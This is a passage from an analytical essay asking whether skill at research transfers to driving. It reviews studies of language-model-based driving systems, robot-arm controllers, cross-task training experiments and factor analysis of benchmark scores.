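People extend their abilities with tools, and we usually give them credit for the results. An engineer who can't multiply ten-digit numbers in her head can still get the answer with a calculator. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) argues that a language model can likewise use a robot as a tool, just as it uses a calculator or a web search, and that a car might be as easy for it to control as a factory arm. A passenger doesn't care whether the language model or a separate system does the steering. But Isola adds that robots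 controlled by a language model still perform far worse than dedicated systems, and that delays and unreliability remain problems.

The reply is right about what a system could bring about, which is what a car company or a regulator needs to know. But it doesn't show that skill at research carries over to unrelated tasks, because building a driver in simulation is much more like writing papers than like driving. The inputs, the outputs and the consequences of a mistake are all closer to those of research. If a good research model turned out to be good at building drivers, that would be transfer between two similar tasks.

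It also matters whether the model built the tool itself. Agents in the football experiment won without a graphics processor when they had full access to the simulation, but every winning agent reused the opposing team's walking network. That was sensible engineering, but it shows very little about whether the agents could have taught a robot to walk. Similarly, a model asked to produce a driving controller could install openpilot and adjust a few settings. A fair test would measure how well the ready-made parts perform without the model and credit the model only with the difference it makes. On the standard tasks for the kitchen arm, the ready-made parts did better without the model.

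## Whether training on text and images helps a model that is then taught to drive

Developers can teach a language model to drive by fine-tuning it on recordings of people driving, instead of asking it to build a driving program. The model has already gone through pretraining, a first, broad stage of training on an enormous amount of text and images. If pretraining makes it a better driver, something it learned from text and images has carried over to a very different task. But training on general text and images is different from practice at writing papers, so experiments on pretraining are only indirect evidence about whether research skill carries over to driving.

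### From chatbot to driver

In 2022 DeepMind's Gato used a single network to play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. This showed that one system can do very different tasks, but not that learning to chat had helped it stack blocks. A year later, Google DeepMind's RT-2 gave better evidence that training on text and images from the web can help a model control a robot. RT-2 was an early vision-language-action model, which output a robot arm's movements as text. The robot could act on ideas missing from its own recordings, such as choosing a toy dinosaur when asked for an extinct animal, but it didn't learn new kinds of movement from the web. Later systems mostly kept this approach, but many added a small network that outputs exact numbers instead of text (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *VLM4VLA*).

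Driving systems work in much the same way. The vision part of the model turns camera pictures into lists of numbers, and the language part processes these together with a route instruction such as "turn left". The model outputs a path, usually as a series of points for the car to reach over the next few seconds, and ordinary control software converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking. During fine-tuning, the model learns to match the path a driver took. Some developers then use reinforcement learning to favour paths that score well for qualities such as safety and progress. *Poutine* (2025) describes a system that went through both stages and won that year's Waymo challenge for driving from camera images.

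### EMMA, a driver made from Gemini

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Waymo built mainly on Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small version of Google's Gemini. The system receives video from cameras all around the car, along with a route command and the car's recent positions written as text. It outputs the car's future positions, also as text. Training it to plan requires no labeling by hand, because the correct answer is where the car went next in the recording.

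The researchers measured the value of Gemini's pretraining by training the same network twice on nuScenes, a public dataset with about six hours of driving. One copy started from Gemini's weights and the other from random ones. The pretrained copy's predictions of the car's position over the next three seconds were off by 0.32 metres on average and the other copy's by 0.37, so pretraining cut the error by about 14 percent.

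That gain is real, but the test is weak. Ego-MLP, an earlier program that used only the car's own motion and no camera images, had an error of 0.35 metres, which is lower than the error of the copy of EMMA that started from random weights. Most cars carry on much as before for the next three seconds, so a program can score well without any information about the road. The test is also open-loop, meaning that the program's predictions are scored but never used to steer the car.

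Further training on Waymo's own collection of 24 million driving scenes also helped, reducing the error to 0.29 metres. On a Waymo benchmark that covers the next five seconds, a version of EMMA based on another Google model, PaLI-X, had an error of 0.80 metres, compared with 0.68 for the Gemini version. The extra driving data brought the PaLI-X version down to 0.68 as well, so in this case a large amount of driving data made up for a worse starting model.

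Hwang and colleagues also trained one model on three driving tasks together: planning a path, locating objects in three dimensions and tracing the lanes. It was 5.5 percent better at locating objects and 2.4 percent better at tracing lanes than models trained on a single task. Planning improved by 1.4 percent, but the standard deviation was 2.8 percent, so this could easily be chance. When they combined planning with only lane tracing, planning got 1.4 percent worse, which could also be chance. The researchers present these results as evidence that the tasks help one another. That seems right for the two perception tasks, but there is no clear evidence that either one helped with planning, even though all three tasks use pictures of the same kinds of road. We should expect even less help from a task as different from driving as writing papers.

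EMMA did benefit from putting its reasoning into words. Its planning improved by 6.7 percent when it first listed the important objects, described what they were doing and stated a decision, such as keeping to a low speed. Describing the weather and the type of road didn't help. The model also traced lanes better when the coordinates were written with brackets and punctuation, as in ordinary writing, which the researchers credit to Gemini's training on language.

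Li, Liu and Ma (2026), in *TPS-Drive*, argue that text is a poor format for positions because it loses the geometry, so two points close together on the road can look different as strings of digits. Their system uses a coded map of the surroundings instead. On nuScenes it had the same average error as EMMA, 0.32 metres, and its planned paths led to slightly fewer collisions (0.10 percent against 0.12). The objection is reasonable, but writing positions as text doesn't seem to have made EMMA much worse on this test.

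### Routine driving and rare situations

Results on individual scenes can show where pretraining helps, which an average error can't. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined such results in *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*. They connected the same type of path planner to either a vision-language model or an image-only network. They tested both on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes that scores each planned path on factors such as collisions, progress and comfort. The planner with the vision-language model scored 90.8 out of 100, and the best image-only version scored 88.9.

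The scores for the two planners differed drastically in 279 scenes:

| Type of scene | Scenes | Vision-language model did better | Image-only network did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lane keeping | 92 | 37 | 55 |
| Intersections | 78 | 58 | 20 |
| Narrow roads or unclear edges | 44 | 34 | 10 |
| Curves, merges and ramps | 38 | 23 | 15 |
| Work zones and cones | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Hidden objects or dense clutter | 12 | 12 | 0 |

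The vision-language model did better in 74 percent of the complex scenes but only 40 percent of the simple ones. Its overall lead is less certain, because a more conservative count with a lower threshold gave 159 wins to 153.

A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Ang and colleagues separated the features the two planners shared from those only one had, and trained new planners on different combinations. A planner trained on only the shared features scored highly in 33 of the 187 complex scenes. Adding the features specific to the image-only version raised this to 37, while adding those specific to the vision-language version raised it to 86.

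The vision-language model had also received extra training on driving scenes before the comparison began, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining on text. Ang and colleagues say that they compared two practical ways of building a driver and did not equalize the earlier training.

Pretraining on pictures alone can also help a great deal. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained three driving planners to make their internal features resemble those of a pretrained vision network. On a newer version of NAVSIM, the planners gained 5.4, 7.4 and 10.9 points in ordinary scenes and 4.1, 5.3 and 16.4 points in difficult ones. When they used a vision network with random weights instead, the two planners they tested got slightly worse, so the benefit came from what the network had learned.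 For one planner, the best vision network was DINOv3, which had learned from images without captions and improved the score by 12.1 points. The starting scores and scoring rules differ from those in Ang's study, so we can't say that pictures matter more than text.

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving system designed for rare situations, such as a crash blocking the lane. One model examines the scene and writes a detailed instruction, such as to accelerate cautiously and move slightly left around a construction site, and a second model turns the instruction into a path. In a closed-loop simulation with 220 scenarios, the system scored 90.7, while SimLingo, the best earlier system in the comparison, scored 85.9. On 11 rare scenarios, its lead grew to 8 points.

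SteerVLA and SimLingo both started from the same small vision-language model, so these gains don't measure the value of pretraining. They show that developers can get more out of a pretrained model by splitting the work, which accounted for 2.9 points of the overall gain, and by training on more detailed descriptions, which accounted for the other 1.9. SteerVLA also took 2.5 seconds to respond on a single graphics processor, a practical problem that didn't show up in the simulation.

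The vision-language model in Ang's study took about 0.28 seconds per decision, whereas the general-purpose models in the Corolla took several seconds. The researchers then let the image-only planner drive by default and used the vision-language model in only about 15 percent of scenes. This cut the average time to 0.15 seconds and gave a score of 91.0.

### The same comparison with robot arms

Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on simulated robot arms. They turned nine vision-language models into robot controllers with the same method, adding less than 1 percent new weights to each. For three of the models, they also trained a copy on the same robot data, starting from random weights. In another set of runs, they kept the pretrained weights but froze the vision part so that training could not change it.

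The table shows how many tasks out of five the arm completed, on average, in a scene whose colours differed from those in training:

| Model | Random starting weights | Pretrained, vision part frozen | Pretrained, all parts trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | 1.38 | 2.86 | 3.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion weights | 1.77 | 2.82 | 4.06 |
| PaliGemma | 1.13 | 0.50 | 3.51 |

Pretraining more than doubled the number of completed tasks. On another test, SimplerEnv in the *VLM4VLA* study, models succeeded 47 to 55 percent of the time with pretraining and less than 19 percent without it. These gains are much larger than the 14 percent reduction in EMMA's error. One likely reason is that training on varied pictures prepares a network for unfamiliar colours, while a car can do well on much of the nuScenes test by continuing to move as it was.

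Pretraining isn't enough by itself. All three models did much worse when their vision part was frozen, and PaliGemma did worse than a copy with no pretraining. Unfamiliar-looking simulated images might explain this, so the researchers trained a model on real photographs paired with the robot movements that followed, then froze its vision part and taught it to control the simulated arm. The success rate rose from 28 to 46 percent if the vision part could change during the training on photographs, but stayed at 28 percent if it was frozen then too. The vision part evidently needed to learn which details matter for movement, and describing pictures had not taught it that.

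Extra practice at answering questions didn't help the arm either. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave models further training on tasks such as pointing to objects, judging distances and answering questions about robot recordings. Training on one set of questions raised a model's score on that type of question by 60 percent, but the average number of tasks the arm completed fell from 3.86 to 3.76. All seven kinds of extra training left the arm performing slightly worse. This suggests that a model that can answer more questions about a kind of scene won't necessarily act better in it.

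Training on data from one machine can help a model control another. In 2023 a large group of laboratories pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot in a dataset called Open X-Embodiment, and controllers trained on the pool often did better than those trained on one laboratory's data alone. *Poutine* reports something similar for cars. Its model scored 7.74 on Waymo's validation scenes although its driving pretraining had included no Waymo recordings, and the final version scored 7.99 on the test scenes. This transfer is much nearer than transfer from text to driving, because the model still learns from camera images and paths.

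### Whether benchmark scores predict control

If general ability carried over to robots, the models with the best benchmark scores should make the best controllers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked this for their nine models. For the Qwen models, they averaged scores on 18 benchmarks, including difficult science questions, mathematics and spatial reasoning. For the other models, they used the fewer benchmarks available and lowered the scores.

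The correlation between this general score and success with the arm was 0.84 on Calvin, the test in the table above, but −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on a third test, Libero. With nine models, a correlation weaker than about 0.67 in either direction is hard to distinguish from chance. So general ability predicted control on one of the three tests, and the other two results are compatible with no relationship.

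The smallest model, KosMos-2, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. Size didn't help much within the Qwen3-VL family, where a model with 2 billion weights completed slightly more Calvin tasks than one with 30 billion. The general scores are rough, especially for the models without a full set of results, and nine models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, anyone choosing a model to control an arm would do better to test it on the arm than to rely on its average score.

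*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) describes another possible predictor, a score calculated from a model's internal features on recorded robot data before the model has had any robot training. The researchers compare this score with the success rates from Zhang and Chen's study. The score uses examples of movement, so it could be useful even if question-and-answer benchmarks are not.

### What a model can lose

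Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining, so a model that learns to drive may get worse at using language. Gao and colleagues describe this as a key difficulty, because predicting movements is so unlike the tasks in pretraining. A model that writes papers could become a competent driver and lose the ability to write them. Driving scores don't measure this loss, so developers who want one system to do both jobs would have to test its writing again after teaching it to drive.

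Freezing the pretrained network would protect its language ability but can make the model worse at acting, as happened with the robot arms. *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) reports that fully freezing the vision-language model also limited driving performance. Gao and colleagues instead use one model for reasoning, whose training stays close to ordinary questions and answers, and another for detailed control. Knowledge insulation puts a separate module in charge of movements and prevents that module's errors from altering the pretrained network. Developers can also mix ordinary language tasks into the driving data so that the model keeps practising them.

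The simplest solution is to keep two copies of the model, one for writing and one for driving. This preserves both skills, but the company then has two specialized models rather than one that can do both.

### What carries over, and what driving data has to add

Recognition carries over most clearly. Hwang and colleagues show EMMA planning to slow down for a squirrel, although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels. They chose this example, so it doesn't show how often EMMA succeeds, but it fits with the robot arms' better performance in unfamiliar surroundings. Common sense about scenes probably carries over too, since the vision-language model in Ang's study did best where a driver has to work out what is going on. Some ability to follow instructions probably does as well, since RT-2 connected an unfamiliar request to a familiar movement.

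A model can recognize what is in a scene without knowing how to drive through it. In one of Gao's examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could roughly describe a construction site blocking the lane but struggled to decide what the car should do next. A model with only about a billion weights, fine-tuned on driving, gave a suitable instruction. The driving recordings had to supply the link between what the camera shows and how far to turn, how hard to brake and when to go. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LMGenDrive* that even a system built around a pretrained language model benefited from first training its vision part on driving. Without that stage, its score in a driving simulator fell from 62 to 55.

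None of this shows that skill at research makes a model better at driving. The pretraining covered a huge range of text and images, and the benefits appeared in models with as few as one or two billion weights. Models that small are very unlikely to write a paper that passes peer review, so the benefits must have come from something else they learned in pretraining.

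## Experiments that train a language model on one kind of task and test it on others

To isolate the effect of one kind of practice, researchers take a pretrained model, train it further on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and test it on other tasks before and after. Apart from chance, any change in the scores comes from the extra training, so these experiments provide the clearest evidence on transfer.

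These experiments show how far the benefits of training on one kind of task usually spread, and when that training does harm. None of them trained a model to write papers or tested one on driving.

### Learning from a teacher and learning by trial

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model (the teacher). Training raises the probability the model assigns to each next word of the teacher's solution.

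In reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the model writes its own solutions. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, earning 1 point for each success and 0 for each failure. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A common method expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from the average, which is about +1.73 for the two successes and −0.58 for the six failures. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely, in proportion to those numbers.

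If all eight tries fail or all eight succeed, every result equals the average and the model learns nothing. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that this happens 43 percent of the time on a task that the model gets right one time in ten. They therefore gave partial credit for each requirement that the model's code met.

This method works only where a program can check the answers, which is easy for a sum or a piece of code and hard for a research paper.

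### Practice at mathematics

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 public models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other kinds of task. Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base. They gave it practice at mathematics only, using three methods: reinforcement learning, imitation of a larger model's solutions with the full reasoning written out, and imitation of the same model's solutions without the long reasoning. The scores are averages over four benchmarks each:

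| Practice at mathematics | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitation, full reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, no long reasoning | 32.3 | 45.2 | 29.0 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores they report average 51.0.)

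Much of the apparent improvement in other kinds of reasoning comes from the planning benchmark that also inflated the Transferability Index. All three training methods raised the score on that benchmark enormously, so the starting model may mainly have had trouble giving its answers in the expected form. On the other three benchmarks, which cover science, programming and medicine, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6 to 46.2, while the two imitation methods hardly changed it, ending at 37.5 and 35.7.

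Imitation also made the model much worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After the model imitated the full reasoning, its mathematics score rose by 22 points, but its score for following instructions fell from 69 to 42, and its score on a test of spotting made-up information fell from 36 to 2.

Huan and colleagues at first credited this to reinforcement learning itself, but in the version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, they conclude that the key factor is whether a model trains on its own outputs. Supervised training on those outputs can transfer well too. A plausible reason is that a model's own solutions are already fairly likely, so favouring the good ones takes only small changes. Copying a teacher means producing words that the model would rarely have chosen, which changes weights that also serve other tasks.

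The measurements only partly support this account. Reinforcement learning changed the model's next-word probabilities far less than imitation did. But Huan and colleagues also measured how far the model's internal features had moved. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was nearly equal, at 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after imitation of the full reasoning. Yet the first model improved on these tasks and the second lost more than half of its score, so the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation.

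### Where the benefit runs out

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee transfer either. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 public models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. They used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine. On average, the models scored 2.9 points higher after reinforcement learning in the fields used for that training and 3.2 points lower in the others.

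Only six of the 18 models improved outside the fields they had practised. However, three models lost more than 20 points each, and without them the average would have been a small gain. One of the three, a coding model with 7 billion weights, also shows why large gains need checking. Its score on basic programming problems rose from 0.5 to 77 percent, while its score on legal questions fell from 62 to 18 percent. A coding model that scores 0.5 percent on basic problems is probably not answering in a form the test can read, so much of the gain may have little to do with programming skill.

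The 18 models had trained on different data with different methods, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from one field. Training on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 3.1 points and lowered the average elsewhere by 1.8, although it helped somewhat with programming. The clearest loss was on a finance benchmark, where the score fell from 52 to 45. Scores on the other four knowledge-intensive benchmarks changed by less than 3 points, two up and two down. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, Llama-3.2-3B, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. So training on mathematics doesn't always lower the average elsewhere, but little of the benefit spread to other fields in either experiment.

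Hu and colleagues think that gains carry over when two fields call for similar reasoning. To measure similarity, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 problems and GPT-4o label each step of the reasoning, for example as planning, carrying out an operation or checking. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of fields using the Jeffreys divergence:

J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two fields. J is 0 when both fields have the same mix of steps. If one field were half planning and half calculation, and the other 70 percent planning and 30 percent calculation, J would be about 0.17. The measured J was 0.18 for mathematics and programming, 0.29 for mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 for programming and knowledge-intensive tasks.

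This fits the finding that mathematics and programming help each other. But the divergence between two fields is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why the transfer was not. Practice on knowledge-intensive problems made the small model better at mathematics, while practice at mathematics made it worse at knowledge-intensive problems. Practice on knowledge-intensive problems also made it worse at that kind of problem. The researchers suggest that law, medicine and finance have too little in common for practice at one to help with another.

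A developer can get around this by training on many fields at once. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, put together 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. The two models they trained on this mixture beat leading open models by 7.3 and 7.8 percent on 17 tasks. Because those tasks came from the same six fields, the result is mostly evidence that training on several fields improves performance in those fields, and gives little evidence about performance in a seventh.

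### Practice at acting in an unfamiliar environment

Most of these benchmarks ask for one answer, whereas a driver has to act, look at the result and act again. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied this kind of task in five environments that a model experiences as text. It shops on a website in WebShop, answers questions using search results in SearchQA, crafts items for a game in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld and moves around a grid in BabyAI. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion weights in one environment at a time, then tested it in all five:

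| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, practice raised the score by about 41 points in the environment where it took place and by 3.4 points, about a twelfth as much, in the others. A smaller model, with 3 billion weights, gained 51 points in the practice environment and 3.3 in the others.

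The largest benefit was between two environments that both involve searching. A model that had practised in SearchQA learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search bar, and its WebShop score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. In the two environments that involve moving around, the same practice lowered the score for household chores from 26.6 to 16.8 and raised the score on the grid from 67.0 to 80.3. Going from looking things up to moving around is the closest these experiments come to going from research to driving, and the results give no reason to expect a reliable benefit.

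The worst case of negative transfer was in the larger model, whose WebShop score dropped from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list and then struggled to choose valid actions without one. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The explanation may be right for the larger model, but training on BabyAI doesn't always make a model worse at WebShop.

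Training in a second environment barely reduced the model's performance in the first. After training in WebShop, the model scored 86.5 there, and after further training in TextCraft it scored 86.3. Gains that came only from transfer were easier to lose. When the model trained in TextCraft without first training in WebShop, its WebShop score rose to 38.3, but further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0, below its starting point.

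### Puzzles that improve mathematics

Some experiments found much more transfer. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on four kinds of logic puzzle and no mathematics problems. They tested it on very hard mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was correct. The model solved 16 percent before the puzzle training and 23 percent after imitating another model's puzzle solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles raised this to 29 percent, or to 36 percent when it also rewarded unusual correct solutions.

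That is more than double the starting score, but allowing 32 attempts is generous. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 48 percent chance of solving it at least once in 32. A driver gets only one attempt, and when the model had only one, rewarding unusual solutions helped modestly.

The model had also learned mathematics before the experiment began. Maniparambil and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, to test whether puzzles would help it use that mathematics. In the imitation stage, the model learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model, whose way of reasoning could have helped with mathematics whatever the subject of the examples. This concern about imitation applies only to the first 7 points of the gain, because the model learned from its own attempts after that.

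### Games that improve general reasoning

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by having them play three simple text games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0 to 44.5. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4. Scores did not improve when the model trained against an opponent that moved at random.

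Models that had already had more training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which can already follow instructions, improved by 2.0 points, and a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's model improved by 1.4. Any further training might therefore have produced part of the first model's 10.5-point gain. Today's paper-writing systems have had a great deal of such training, so the smaller figures are probably a better guide to them.

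*SPIRAL* used only three games, and *Stratagem* (2026) argues that such training tends to teach tricks that work only in the game. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new games and trained a small model to imitate how a larger one played them. The small model's average on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5, then to 64.9 after reinforcement learning on its own games. With the same amount of imitation on only the three original games, it reached 60.6. More variety helped, as we would expect from Baxter's theory, but only by about 2 points.

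Li and colleagues also had the small model imitate the same teacher on reasoning problems that weren't games, and it reached 60.8. It is impressive that games prepared a model for reasoning tests slightly better than ordinary reasoning problems did. But the difference is so small that most of the gain probably comes from copying how the teacher reasons, whatever the subject of the examples.

### Office work that improves programming

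In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 122 billion weights, on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, and a successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 steps. They first trained the model to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, then used reinforcement learning. Its success rate on new office tasks of the same kind rose from 10.0 to 27.5 percent.

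The model also got better at software engineering, although none of the training tasks involved it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 problems from real software projects, its success rate rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent, which means it solved about 42 more problems. On a benchmark of difficult command-line work, its score rose from 44.9 to 47.7 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

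The two kinds of work overlapped somewhat, since some of the office tasks used a command line, which programmers also rely on. The stronger model may also have passed on habits from its own training in programming. The researchers ran the training only once and didn't test the two stages separately. They also work for Surge AI, the company that built the tasks. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same model and scores, so it helps to explain the result but doesn't replicate it.

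Mehta and colleagues trained another model on 1,700 coding tasks, and it showed near transfer. It improved on all six coding benchmarks they tried, by 5 to 20 points. On SWE-Bench Pro it gained 4.7 points, slightly less than the office-trained model. This doesn't show that office work is better practice for coding, because the coding model started at 60.1 percent and had different problems left to solve.

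### Why practice at one task helps with another

The simplest explanation is that puzzles and mathematics reward the same habits. Maniparambil and colleagues looked for these habits by splitting the model's written reasoning into labelled steps. Before puzzle training, the model averaged 2.8 steps per attempt at a hard mathematics problem and almost never checked its work. After imitating puzzle solutions, it averaged 19.6 steps and checked its work four times. Reinforcement learning then doubled the length of its longest unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking. It also made the model 70 percent less likely to try a guess and 80 percent less likely to abandon a bad approach. Rewarding unusual solutions brought both habits back, and the model solved more problems.

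Liu and colleagues found that some habits carried over from games to mathematics better than others. Late in training, their model considered the possible cases one by one in 72 percent of its games and 71 percent of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of mathematics solutions, presumably because few of those problems require it. Habits and scores rose together, but neither study trained a model in one habit alone to measure how much of the improvement that habit accounts for.

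Training may also help a model use knowledge it already has. Ritchie and colleagues favour this explanation for the office experiment, since spreadsheets and calendars can't have taught the model how a particular software project works. Training did change how the model worked. It ran a formal test in 73.3 percent of programming attempts, up from 37.5 percent, and added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. In an office example, the original model divided clicks by store visits instead of the reverse, noticed that this gave conversion rates above 100 percent, and carried on anyway. The trained model did the calculation correctly.

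If this explanation is correct, training on other tasks would probably help less with driving than with programming. Practice can help a model apply what it knows about programming, and it knows a lot because the internet is full of code. General-purpose models have probably seen little driving data, so a model with better working habits would have much less knowledge of driving to apply.

Some of the apparent transfer may instead come from test material that was already in the pretraining data. A model might have seen a benchmark problem during pretraining but become able to recall the answer only after further training. That would look like transfer but would not help with a new task. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect their starting model's training data, and none of these studies measures how much such overlap contributed. Testing on material newer than the model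 reduces the problem. In the coding study, the improvement held up on benchmarks that appeared after the researchers had collected their training tasks, but they don't establish that the starting model also predates those benchmarks.

Forgetting works against all of these benefits, and a test score shows only the net effect. A model that gains 5 points from better habits and loses 7 from forgetting will score 2 points lower. Some experiments may therefore have found little transfer because training caused too much forgetting, rather than because the tasks had nothing in common. Training methods that cause less forgetting might produce more transfer than these studies found.

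### How far apart the tasks really are

Office work and fixing software are quite similar for a language model, so transfer between them is a smaller step than it would be for an office worker, who usually can't fix a software project. In both, the model reads text, issues commands and gets text back, with time to think and chances to correct mistakes. Mathematics, logic puzzles, legal questions and tic-tac-toe also reached the models as text, and even the household in ALFWorld exists only as written descriptions.

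The experiments therefore changed the subject and often the rules, but they didn't test most of the differences between writing papers and driving. No model had to switch from reading text to interpreting live camera images, from producing words to producing steering angles, or from a situation that stays the same while it works to one that keeps changing. The step labels that Hu and colleagues used to compare fields don't apply to driving, since a person keeping a car in its lane isn't restating a question or setting up variables.

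Checking seems more likely to be useful in a car than the other habits that spread in these experiments. The office-trained model tested its code far more often, although its training had not specifically rewarded testing. In the Corolla, GPT-6 Astra also checked the cameras much more often on its successful drive than on the failed one before it. A model that had learned from research to check its results might also look at the road more often. It would still have to judge from the picture where the lane goes and how far to turn the wheel, and practice with text helps very little with either.

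## How scores on different benchmarks move together across models

Benchmark scores show a strong pattern across models, in which those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. If this pattern extends to driving, a model's research scores could predict how well it drives, even if practice at research did nothing for its driving. Insurers similarly use a driver's age to predict crashes without needing to know exactly why young drivers crash more. Whether the pattern extends to driving depends on what produces it.

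### Finding a factor in a table of scores

Suppose five models take four tests:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 |

The first three columns are similar but not identical. Correlation measures how closely two columns move together. It is 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Maths has a correlation of 0.8 with both coding and science, and the correlation between coding and science is 0.7.

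Factor analysis is a way to check whether a few unobserved quantities, which statisticians call factors, could account for correlations like these. With one factor, every model has a single level of it. The model's result on a test, counted in standard deviations from the average, is then

result = loading × level of the factor + a part specific to that test

Each test has its own loading, which measures how closely results on the test follow the factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

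- maths loading × coding loading = 0.8
- maths loading × science loading = 0.8
- coding loading × science loading = 0.7

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives the square of the maths loading, 0.64 / 0.7 ≈ 0.91. The maths loading is therefore about 0.96, and the other two are about 0.84 each. A squared loading is the share of a test's variation associated with the factor, which is 91 percent for maths and 70 percent for each of the others, or 77 percent on average.

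Driving has correlations of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 with the other tests, so its loading on the general factor is close to zero. Someone who had only the first three columns would find a strong general factor, but couldn't tell from the calculation that it is useless for predicting driving. The calculation also doesn't show what the factor is. It could be an ability, the model's size, its age or how much money the developer spent.

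### One strong factor in real scores

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard had complete scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model with one setting for how much it reasons. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling a bank customer's request. The other eight cover science questions, physics problems, coding, long documents and following instructions.

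Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. The average rank correlation, which compares the order of the models instead of their exact scores, was 0.79. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the strength of each with the strength expected from random data. Only the first factor was stronger than expected, at 9.53 against 1.79 for random data. The second was weaker, at 0.91 against 1.57.

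If only one factor is extracted, it accounts for all of the shared variation by definition, so Zhu extracted three to see how dominant the first was. Their squared loadings added up to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor accounts for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks share.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a single factor, which accounted for 75 percent of all variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. These scores also came from Artificial Analysis, which makes the result weaker as independent confirmation.

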